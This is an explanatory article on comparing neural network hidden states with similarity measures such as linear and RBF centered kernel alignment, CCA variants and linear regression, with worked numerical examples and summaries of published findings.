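# Measuring the similarity of neural network hidden states and their stability when inputs change

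## Hidden states and the problem of comparing them

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A representation similarity measure compares the hidden states of two networks on the same inputs, or of one network at two different steps, and returns a score for how alike they are. Researchers use these scores to study whether two networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, organise their inputs in the same way, and whether the layers of a small network have counterparts in a large one. Researchers can also use the scores to measure how much a network's hidden states change when someone rewords a sentence or renames a variable. The most widely used measure is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi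 and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing networks.

### From a text to an activation matrix

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Curved Inference* (2025) sets out the first steps: a tokeniser splits the text and gives each token an ID number, and the model looks that number up in a learned table to get a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from the vectors at other positions in the text. The feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their result to what was already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

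$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the vector the network computes at layer $\ell$ for one input or one token of it. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and uses the result to compute a probability for every possible next token.

*Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) points out that, because of the addition, a layer updates the existing hidden state rather than replacing it. If the additions are small, neighbouring layers will look alike largely regardless of what either has learned.

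A text of twenty tokens has twenty hidden states at every layer, so getting one vector per text means picking a token or taking an average. This choice matters more than it seems and has its own section below. Once it is made, running 1,000 sentences through a model whose hidden states have 512 entries gives 1,000 vectors at each layer. Stacking a layer's vectors as rows gives a 1,000 by 512 table called the activation matrix, which in general has n rows for inputs and p columns for features. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, uses the same layout. Each row is the layer's vector for one input, and each column is the activity of one unit, or neuron, across all the inputs.

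### Why units have no partners

Comparing two activation matrices for the same 1,000 sentences column by column, unit 1 with unit 1 and unit 2 with unit 2, doesn't work. One reason is that the order of the units is arbitrary, since nothing in training determines which unit learns which function. If two units in a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, two columns of the matrix change places, but the network computes exactly the same outputs.

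Layers can also differ in width, so the 700th unit of a layer with 1,024 units has no counterpart in a layer with 512. Neuroscientists have met the same problem when comparing brains. In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) argue that a neuron-to-neuron match between individuals cannot exist because different individuals have different numbers of neurons.

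Even with equal widths and the best re-ordering, the columns may not match, because two networks can spread the same information over their units differently. For example, one network might have a unit for the length of a sentence and another for its tone, while a second network has one unit for length plus tone and one for length minus tone. A later layer can recover either quantity from either network by weighting the two units, but no unit in the second network behaves like any unit in the first. The second set of points is the first set rotated, apart from a change of scale and perhaps a mirror flip.

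In a transformer, such a rotation can leave the model's output unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses this fact to compress models, sketches why. The method rotates every hidden state that passes between layers, then adjusts the weights that read from the hidden state to undo the rotation and the weights that write to it to reapply it. The values inside each layer stay the same, and so does the output. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves this for any input sequence and points out that a rotated copy of someone else's model can therefore generally escape detection. Whether an arbitrary rotation works depends on the normalisation step. One common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its size, which a rotation does not change. Another, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes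 that an arbitrary rotation does not pass through this step unchanged, because the subtraction treats one direction in the space differently from all others.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether training actually produces networks that differ by a rotation, using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, each trained from a different random seed. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one copy and then applied it to another. A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states into a dictionary of features and rebuilds them from it. It rebuilt the second copy's hidden states less accurately than predicting their mean every time would have. McCann then fitted a single rotation between the two copies on one batch of data. With the hidden states rotated, the same autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of their variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its result on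 the copy it was trained on. A column-by-column comparison would have missed nearly all of this similarity. The copies have only 70 million parameters each, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds for models above 10 billion.

### Comparing arrangements instead

The way around this problem is to compare how each network arranges the same inputs relative to one another, rather than what individual units do. For example, one can check whether both networks place sentence 1 close to sentence 2 and far from sentence 3. This comparison is possible because both networks process the same sentences.

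The idea of comparing relations is older than modern neural networks. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, trace it to the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who in 1970 compared two sets of relations among the same objects instead of comparing the objects' representations directly, as others had. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, applied it to artificial networks to answer the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had argued that nobody could say whether two networks represent things alike without first knowing that the dimensions of their state spaces mean the same. Laakso and Cottrell replied that the distances between hidden states are enough. They measured the distance between every pair of hidden states within each network, then correlated the two lists of distances.

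Their test case was a set of small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Five networks with different random starting weights agreed closely, with correlations above 0.87. Networks that received the samples in different numerical encodings also agreed, with correlations above 0.8 for three of the four encodings. That last figure may not be strong evidence by itself, because two of those three encodings had a correlation of nearly 1 before any network processed them, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each.

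The approach takes its name and standard form from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini introduced it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) as a way to relate brain recordings to computer models, whose units have no obvious counterparts among the recording channels. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used it to compare monkeys and humans by showing the same 92 pictures to two monkeys and four people. They had electrode recordings from 674 single neurons in the monkeys and brain scans of the people, from which they used activity in 316 small blocks of tissue per person. Within each species, they computed a dissimilarity for every pair of pictures, defined as one minus the correlation between the two patterns of activity. The resulting two 92 by 92 tables matched strikingly despite the different kinds of measurement. Both separated animate from inanimate objects and put faces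 close together, and they also agreed on finer differences within the categories. In *Representational geometry* (2013), Kriegeskorte and Kievit call the move from patterns to dissimilarities a trick that removes the need for any mapping between units.

### Centering and the Gram matrix

Kornblith and colleagues build their measure on the same kind of table, but fill it with the inner products between the hidden states of every pair of inputs. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large when two long vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions. This n-by-n table is called the Gram matrix, and it equals $XX^\top$, where $X$ is the activation matrix.

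Before computing it, one normally centers the activation matrix by subtracting each column's average over the inputs from that column. In an invented example with three sentences and a layer of only two units, each unit averages 3.

| Input | Hidden state | After centering |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The cat sat on the mat" | (4, 1) | (1, −2) |
| B: "A cat was sitting on the mat" | (3, 2) | (0, −1) |
| C: "Interest rates rose in March" | (2, 6) | (−1, 3) |

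Without centering, the inner product of A and B is 4×3 + 1×2 = 14, and that of A and C is 4×2 + 1×6 = 14 as well. Sentence A looks no closer to its paraphrase than to the news about interest rates, because all three vectors share a large common offset. Centering removes the offset, and the Gram matrix becomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | −7 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| C | −7 | −3 | 10 |

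Now A and B are on one side and C is on the other. Suppose a second network holds the centered vectors (2.2, −0.4), (0.8, −0.6) and (−3, 1) for the same sentences. None of its columns matches a column of the first network. But its inner product for A and B is 2.2×0.8 + 0.4×0.6 = 2, as in the first network, and the other entries of the Gram matrix also match, because the second network's vectors are the first network's vectors rotated. The Gram matrix would still be three by three if the layer had 2,000 units, so networks of different widths can be compared. Linear CKA is the cosine between two such centered Gram matrices, each written out as a vector.

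However, some differences between networks change the Gram matrix without changing the output. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use the fact that the matrix is a sum of contributions, one from each unit. Adding a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero changes the matrix but not the output. Copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies doubles that unit's contribution, again without affecting the output. Using uncentered Gram matrices, they found pairs of networks with one hidden layer that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated matrices, and pairs that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones. They also give conditions under which selecting the solution with the smallest norm removes the ambiguity. Without some such condition,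 the arrangement of the inputs reflects how a network computes its function and is only an uncertain guide to which function it computes.

### Two meanings of "invariance"

The literature uses the word "invariance" for two different things, and they are easy to confuse once both appear in the same experiment.

A measure is invariant to rotation if rotating either set of hidden states does not change the score. More generally, in the notation of Klabunde and colleagues, a measure m is invariant to a family of transformations if $m(R, R') = m(\varphi(R), \varphi'(R'))$ for all representations R and R' and all transformations φ and φ' in the family. Similarly, comparing two maps of the same country by the distances between towns gives the same result if one map is rotated.

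A network has input invariance if its hidden states, or the relations among them, do not change when the input changes in a given way. People have something similar for faces, since they can recognize a friend both from the front and in profile. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe how this invariance emerges in the brains of macaques. In the middle face patches, regions that respond to faces, different individuals seen from the same angle evoke similar activity patterns. In the anterior patch, each individual evokes similar patterns from different angles.

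The first kind of invariance can hide a failure of the second. Suppose that translating 1,000 English sentences into French applied the same rotation to all their hidden states. A measure that ignores rotation would give a perfect score because the relations among the hidden states would be unchanged, even though nearly all the vectors would have moved. Whether that counts as stability depends on what the next layer uses. A claim of "invariant representations" is hard to assess until its author says whether the relations or the vectors are invariant.

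### What gets compared with what

The simplest comparison is between two layers of one model, using the activation matrix each layer produces on the same set of inputs. Comparing two models also uses the same inputs, but takes one layer from each network. The networks may differ in their random seed, width or entire architecture. In both cases, matching rows of the two matrices belong to the same input, as the definition in Klabunde and colleagues requires.

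Comparing an input with a changed version of it loosens that requirement. The model and the layer stay fixed, and row 17 holds the hidden state of an original sentence (the anchor) in one matrix and of its changed version (the variant) in the other. The mathematics still works, since it only needs the rows to be paired. But someone now has to judge whether the two texts share the property that matters. If a paraphrase has subtly changed the meaning, a lower score may be correct.

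## How linear centered kernel alignment works

Linear CKA takes two activation matrices for the same n inputs and returns a score from 0 to 1. The formula is much older than its use on neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues point out that it equals the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and a coefficient that Tucker proposed in 1951 in work on factor analysis. The name comes from machine learning, where a kernel is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number for how similar they are. Alvarez's *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit* traces CKA to research on learning a good kernel for a task, which needed a way to measure how similar two kernels are. CKA is called linear when it uses the simplest kernel, the inner product.

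### From two activation matrices to one score

In a small invented example, a layer with two units has the hidden states (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for four inputs A, B, C and D. These points are the corners of a square. A second layer has the same hidden states but with the first unit's activity tripled, which gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). X is the first layer's activation matrix, and Y is the second's.

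Centering comes first. In matrix notation, it means multiplying X by $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ is an n-by-n table of ones. Every column in the example already averages zero, so nothing changes. The next step is to form the two Gram matrices:

$$K = XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 & -2 \\ 0 & 2 & -2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 & 2 & 0 \\ -2 & 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad L = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & -8 & -10 \\ 8 & 10 & -10 & -8 \\ -8 & -10 & 10 & 8 \\ -10 & -8 & 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

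In the square, A is opposite D and at right angles to B and C. In the stretched layer, A and B are close together, with an inner product of 8, because the tripled unit has the same value for both.

To compare the two tables, multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products. The sum here is 160. Dividing it by $(n-1)^2$ gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent:

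$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the Gram matrices are not already centered, the two copies of H center them.

HSIC on its own makes a poor similarity score because it grows with the size of the hidden states. The HSIC of the square with itself is 32/9, or about 3.6, while its HSIC with the stretched copy is 160/9, or about 17.8. By this count the square resembles the stretched copy five times as much as it resembles itself. CKA fixes this by bringing in the two self-comparisons. With $s_{KL}$ standing for the HSIC of K and L, the score is

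$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s_{KL}}{\sqrt{s_{KK}\, s_{LL}}}$$

The factors of $(n-1)^2$ cancel. The sum for L with itself is 1,312, so the score for the square and its stretched copy is $160/\sqrt{32 \times 1312}$, or 0.78. *SOTAlign* (2026), a paper on aligning vision and language models, includes a proof that this score equals the cosine between the two centered Gram matrices.

The division has a statistical cost. HSIC has an unbiased estimator, meaning a formula whose average over many random samples of inputs is exactly right. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that CKA has none, so corrections can reduce its bias (scores from few inputs tend to come out too high) but cannot remove it entirely. They study a distance built from the same inner product, which does have an unbiased estimator. Leaving aside constant factors, its square is

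$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K) + \mathrm{HSIC}(L, L) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)$$

Unlike CKA, this distance depends on scale. Doubling every hidden state in the square leaves CKA at 1 but makes the distance greater than zero. Xiong and colleagues argue only that the distance is easier to estimate from limited data, not that it is the better measure in general.

### The same score computed from units

The calculation so far compares every pair of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues show that comparing every pair of units gives the same answer. The trace of a product of matrices does not change when the last matrix moves to the front, so for centered X and Y

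$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y) = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2$$

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Applying the same step to the denominator gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

In the example, $Y^\top X$ is a two-by-two table with 12 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its squared entries again sum to 12² + 4² = 160.

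The unit-based form needs less memory than the Gram form when there are more inputs than units, and more memory when there are fewer. Each Gram matrix has n² entries, while each table in the unit-based form has about p², where p is the number of units. For 50,000 inputs and layers of 512 units, that is 2.5 billion entries against about 262,000, and one can add up the smaller table batch by batch without holding all the hidden states in memory. For 200 inputs and layers of 4,096 units, the Gram matrix has only 40,000 entries and the unit-based table has nearly 17 million.

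The unit-based form can also be read in terms of covariance. Each entry of $Y^\top X$, divided by n − 1, is the covariance between one unit in the first layer and one in the second, which measures how far the two rise and fall together across the inputs. The numerator is therefore proportional to the sum of squared covariances over all such pairs, so units don't have to be matched one to one between the layers. Because squares cannot be negative, the score cannot fall below 0, unlike an ordinary cosine.

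A score of 0 means that all of these covariances are zero, but the layers can still be related. Suppose a layer with a single unit has the values −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs, and another layer has the squares of those values, 1, 0 and 1. The first layer fully determines the second, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is also zero.

### What changes the score and what does not

The square shows which differences between layers linear CKA ignores. Each row of the table compares the original square with an altered copy.

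| Alteration | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Rotate the square by 45 degrees | 1 |
| Reflect it in a mirror line | 1 |
| Double every hidden state | 1 |
| Add (5, 2) to every hidden state | 1 |
| Double the first unit only | 0.86 |
| Triple the first unit only | 0.78 |
| Multiply the first unit by 100 | 0.71 |
| Exchange the hidden states of A and B | 0.50 |

Rotating or reflecting the hidden states leaves every inner product unchanged. So does reordering the units, which is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Uniform scaling multiplies the whole Gram matrix by one number, which the normalization removes, and centering removes a shift common to all inputs.

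Stretching the copy in a single direction lowers the score toward a limit of about 0.71. When the stretch is large, the copy is practically a line on which A and B coincide, but it still keeps one of the square's two distinctions between inputs.

The score in the last row of the table has a different cause. After the exchange, the four hidden states still form the same square, but A and B have swapped corners. Linear CKA compares where each input lies relative to the others, so two sets of hidden states can have the same shape and still score below 1. A file that pairs some anchors with the wrong variants would therefore lower the score even if the network were perfectly stable.

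Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should count stretching, even though the next layer could cancel it by adjusting its weights, because stretching affects training. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, makes progress first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so the size of a direction affects what the network learns. They also found that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions, which suggests that the sizes carry information worth comparing. The measure can ignore rotations if the random starting weights favour no direction, because training on rotated hidden states then produces the same distribution of training runs as training on the originals.

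Linear CKA is also a comparison of distances, although its formula contains only inner products. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, proves that centering both the rows and the columns of a table of squared distances, multiplied by −½, gives exactly the centered Gram matrix:

$$\bar{K}_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{ij}^2 - \text{mean of row } i - \text{mean of column } j + \text{mean of all entries}\right)$$

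For A and D in the square, the squared distance is 8 and all three means are 4, so the result is −½ × (8 − 4 − 4 + 4) = −2, as in the Gram matrix above. Because the Gram matrix can be computed from distances in this way, linear CKA is closely related to the older methods that correlate two lists of distances.

### Principal directions and their weights

A third way of writing the score shows which parts of a layer count most. The hidden states in a layer spread out more in some directions than in others. The principal directions are the direction of greatest spread, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to it, and so on. For each one, the Gram matrix has an eigenvector $u^i$, a list of n numbers that places every input along that direction, and an eigenvalue $\lambda^i$, which is proportional to the variance along it. Kornblith and colleagues rewrite linear CKA as

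$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j \lambda_X^i \lambda_Y^j \langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The squared inner product $\langle u_X^i, u_Y^j \rangle^2$ is 1 if direction i of the first layer and direction j of the second spread the inputs out in the same way, and 0 if the two patterns are uncorrelated. The formula weights this agreement for every pair of directions by the variance along each direction. Without the weights, the numerator would be the same as in canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that counts a direction with little variance as much as one with a lot.

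The square's eigenvalues are both 4, and the stretched copy's are 36 and 4. The directions match exactly, so the numerator is 4×36 + 4×4 = 160, and the score is below 1 only because the weights differ.

Because the weights multiply, directions with large variance dominate the score. Suppose two layers each have one direction with variance 10 and ten more with variance 1. If the large directions match perfectly and the small ones have nothing in common, the score is 100/110, or 0.91, even though half of each layer's variance lies in directions the other layer lacks.

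Kornblith and colleagues compared pairs of image classifiers trained from different random starts by applying one network's Gram matrix to the other's principal directions. The two networks shared the largest directions, but the number of shared directions was well below the number of units. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, networks trained to sort pictures into ten classes shared about ten directions.

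Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, connect the same weighting to what a later layer could read out. They consider a linear decoder fitted to predict a target, meaning one number for each input, from the hidden states, with a penalty on large weights. With their version of the penalty, the decoder's outputs are proportional to the Gram matrix times the target. If one decoder is fitted to each layer for the same target, the inner product of their outputs, averaged over random targets and then normalized, is linear CKA. In the stretched layer, a decoder for the first unit's value produces an output nine times as large as in the square, while a decoder for the second unit's value produces the same output in both.

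This gives the score a concrete meaning, but the average is taken over targets whose values are uncorrelated across inputs, and most such targets are arbitrary lists of numbers that nobody would want to decode. Two layers could be similar on the few properties that matter for a task and still have a modest average, or differ on those properties and have a high one. Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing decoders for one specific target when a researcher has a particular hypothesis.

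### The version with an RBF kernel

CKA works with other kernels too. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, which replaces each inner product with

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The RBF kernel's value is 1 for identical hidden states and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between hidden states, so scaling the whole layer up or down doesn't change the CKA score.

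Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis*, describes how squared distance in the space that the kernel defines rises with the original distance and then levels off, so pairs that are far apart all count as about equally far. A small bandwidth therefore emphasizes which inputs are close neighbours, whereas *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) interprets linear CKA as comparing their global arrangement.

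Alvarez proves that Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. For small u, $e^{-u}$ is approximately 1 − u, so with a large bandwidth each kernel value is approximately 1 minus the squared distance divided by 2σ². Centering removes the constant 1 and turns the squared distances, multiplied by −½, into the centered linear Gram matrix, still divided by σ². Normalization then cancels the σ², which leaves linear CKA with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². This result depends on centering. In a two-input example from Alvarez, the uncentered score is 0.80 for the linear kernel and 1 for the Gaussian kernel at every bandwidth.

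For the layers with the values −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, linear CKA is 0. RBF CKA is 0.69 with a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance, 0.26 at 1 times the median, and 0.06 at 2 times. So the RBF kernel can detect a curved relationship that the linear kernel misses, but only if the bandwidth is small enough. If no two inputs share a hidden state, a very small bandwidth makes each hidden state resemble only itself. All Gram matrices then approach the identity matrix, and any two layers score close to 1.

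How small the bandwidth must be for the kernel to behave nonlinearly depends on the data. Alvarez defines a layer's eccentricity as the largest distance between its hidden states divided by the median distance, and recommends a bandwidth below that number when measured in multiples of the median distance. Outliers raise the eccentricity. In layers with very many dimensions, distances tend to become nearly equal, which brings the eccentricity close to 1, its lowest possible value.

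Kornblith and colleagues used bandwidths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median, all below this threshold, and still found that the RBF and linear kernels gave similar results in most experiments. The limit theorem does not explain this similarity, so it is a finding about the networks they studied. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) cites this finding as the reason for using only the linear version, in line with other work of the time.

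### The layer-matching check of 2019

Kornblith and colleagues supported CKA with a test. If two networks differ only in their random starting weights, the layer most similar to the third layer of one should be the third layer of the other. They trained ten small convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of network for images, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. For each layer of each network, they found the layer with the highest CKA score in every other network and counted how often it was at the same depth. The test left out the output layer, and guessing among the remaining nine layers would be right about 11% of the time.

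| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2% |
| CCA and its variants | 1.4% to 15.1% |

Linear regression here means predicting one layer's units from the other's and measuring how much of their variance the prediction explains. One variant of CCA did much worse than guessing, and the others did little better. HSIC and CKA differ only in the normalization, so the gap between their results shows its effect. Without normalization, a layer with large activations can look like the best match for almost any other layer.

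The result helped to make CKA popular, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) still lists it among the most widely used measures. But the large gap is specific to these small image networks. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten transformer models to translate English into German and repeated the check on their encoders, the parts that read the source sentence. They used the hidden states of 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences. Each encoder had 12 sublayers, alternating between attention and feed-forward, and they took hidden states at four points within each sublayer.

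Every measure did far better this time than the 8% expected from guessing. Linear CKA identified the right sublayer between 73.6% and 95.6% of the time, depending on the point. CCA, scored by its mean squared correlation, ranged from 87.8% to 95.3% and beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Linear CKA did worst just after the sublayer's output is added to the running sum, which is where the hidden state $h_\ell$ of a transformer is usually taken. It scored 73.6% there, compared with 95.2% for CCA and 98.1% for RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4. For language models, then, this check gives no reason to prefer linear CKA to CCA, and the results at that point support using the RBF kernel rather than the linear one.

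Linear CKA was more accurate than CCA just after a step that multiplies each unit by its own learned factor. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% before this step to 95.6% after it, while CCA's stayed at 87.8% because CCA ignores any rescaling of individual units. The learned factors evidently carried information that helped distinguish the sublayers.

The check uses only the ranking of the scores, so passing it doesn't show what a score of 0.6 or 0.9 means by itself. Csiszárik and colleagues examined the scores themselves on the same small CNN design and two others. They fed the hidden states from the lower part of one trained network into the upper part of another through a single added layer, which they trained to make the combined network work. On one of the other designs, the combined networks were nearly as accurate as the originals at almost every layer, and on the small CNN, accuracy did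 not collapse at any layer. But combined networks that performed well could differ in their CKA scores.

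## Other measures and what each one ignores

Linear CKA gives a perfect score to two layers that differ only by a rotation, a reflection, a uniform change of scale or a shift. Other measures ignore different sets of changes, so they can rank the same pairs of layers differently. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) sort most measures into two types. One type fits a mapping between the units of two layers, and the more freedom the mapping has, the more differences the measure ignores. The other type, which includes CKA, compares two tables, one for each layer, of how the inputs relate to each other.

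Two examples from the previous section help to compare these measures. In the first, four hidden states form a square, and a copy with one unit's activity tripled has a linear CKA of 0.78 with the original. In the second, two layers share one direction with variance 10, and each also has ten directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other layer's. Their linear CKA is 0.91.

Under the loosest definition, from *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), two representations are similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input, in whatever form. Kornblith and colleagues had rejected mutual information as a similarity score because it cannot distinguish between the layers of some networks. These networks are fully invertible, so one can recompute the input from any layer, and every layer contains the same information.

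### Canonical correlation analysis and its variants

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores every invertible linear map, meaning any linear change to a layer that another linear change can undo. Stretching one direction a hundredfold is an example. The procedure finds the weighted sum of the first layer's units and the weighted sum of the second layer's units that correlate most strongly across the inputs. It then finds the next best pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the narrower layer has no directions left. A common score is the mean of the squared correlations $\rho_i^2$:

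$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1} \rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top Q_X \rVert_F^2}{p_1}$$

Here $p_1$ is the width of the narrower layer. $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are the two layers after whitening, which makes all directions uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. For layers of equal width, this score is the linear CKA of the whitened layers.

Under CCA, the square and its stretched copy score 1, because whitening undoes the stretch. The second pair of layers scores 1/11, or about 0.09, because the one shared direction counts as much as each of the ten unshared ones. So CCA and linear CKA rank the two pairs in opposite order.

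Two variants are meant to reduce the influence of small directions. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) drops the smallest principal directions and runs CCA on the rest, which are usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. In the second example, a 99% threshold keeps all eleven directions and leaves the score at 0.09, while a 50% threshold keeps only the large direction and raises the score to 1.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) keeps every direction but takes a weighted average of the correlations:

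$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j \rangle|$$

The vector $h_i$ is the i-th weighted sum found in the first layer, and $x_j$ is the activity of that layer's j-th unit. A correlation therefore counts for more if it involves more of the first layer's activity.

Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as sensitive to invertible linear maps, while Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, counts it among the measures that would be invariant to them. Both can be right, depending on how closely the two layers match. If an invertible linear map connects the layers, every canonical correlation is 1, so any weighted average of them is also 1. If the layers match only partly, a linear map changes the weights $\alpha_i$ and therefore the score.

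Armenta's test shows why this kind of invariance might be useful. It rescales individual neurons in trained image classifiers and adjusts the rest of each network so that its function stays exactly the same. None of the eight measures that returned a value, including linear CKA, recovered the exact match, though raw CCA and PWCCA would have.

The drawback is that small directions can outweigh the large ones. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared copies of BERT, an early transformer language model, trained from different random seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of another copy than from any other layer of its own network. Linear CKA gave a more plausible result, with layer 7 closer to the other copy's layer 7 than to layer 4 or 10 of its own network. Ding and colleagues suggest that the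 random seed mostly affects small directions, which layers of the same network can easily pass on to each other.

### Why 500 prompts are too few for 4,096 features

Kornblith and colleagues proved in 2019 that any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps fails once a layer has at least as many features as there are inputs. If X and Y are activation matrices with n rows and p columns, where p is at least n, and the rows of each are linearly independent, then some invertible linear map turns X into Y, so the measure can't distinguish them.

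1. Add p − n rows to X to make an invertible p-by-p matrix X′. Do the same for Y to get Y′.
2. Let $A = X'^{-1}Y'$. This matrix is invertible, and $X'A = Y'$.
3. The first n rows of that equation give $XA = Y$.
4. For any third layer Z, a measure s that ignores invertible maps must therefore give $s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$.

So X and Y get the same score when compared with any other layer, whatever values they contain. Repeating the argument for the second layer shows that every pair of such layers gets the same score. Centering makes the problem start slightly earlier. The rows of a centered matrix add up to zero, so at most n − 1 of them can be linearly independent, and the same argument applies to those rows once p reaches n − 1.

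Suppose a researcher runs 500 prompts through a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries. After centering, each column of the activation matrix is a list of 500 numbers that add up to zero. Such lists form a space of 499 dimensions, and 4,096 columns will normally span it. CCA then finds 499 perfect correlations between any two layers, and would find just as many between a layer and a table of random numbers.

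With 5,000 prompts, the theorem no longer applies, but two unrelated random layers would still have an expected $R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}$ of 4,096/4,999, or 0.82. Treating each token as an input gives far more rows. Kornblith and colleagues did this in their translation experiment, where CCA performed well, but an experiment that needs one hidden state per prompt usually can't do this. SVCCA helps only if it keeps few directions relative to the number of prompts.

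### Linear regression

Linear regression predicts each unit of one layer from all the units of the other, then reports the share of the total variance that the predictions explain:

$$R^2_{\mathrm{LR}} = 1 - \frac{\min_B \lVert X - YB \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2} = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X \rVert_F^2}$$

The score ignores any invertible linear map of Y, the layer used to predict X. It ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of X, because directions in X with more variance have more weight. The second pair of layers scores 0.5 because the shared direction holds half of each layer's variance.

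Unlike CKA, regression gives a score that depends on which layer is used to predict the other. Suppose one layer holds the square and another holds only its first unit. Predicting the single unit from the square gives a score of 1, but predicting the square from the single unit gives 0.5, because the unit explains only half of the square's variance. Linear CKA is 0.71 in both orders. Regression is therefore better for testing whether one layer contains the information in another.

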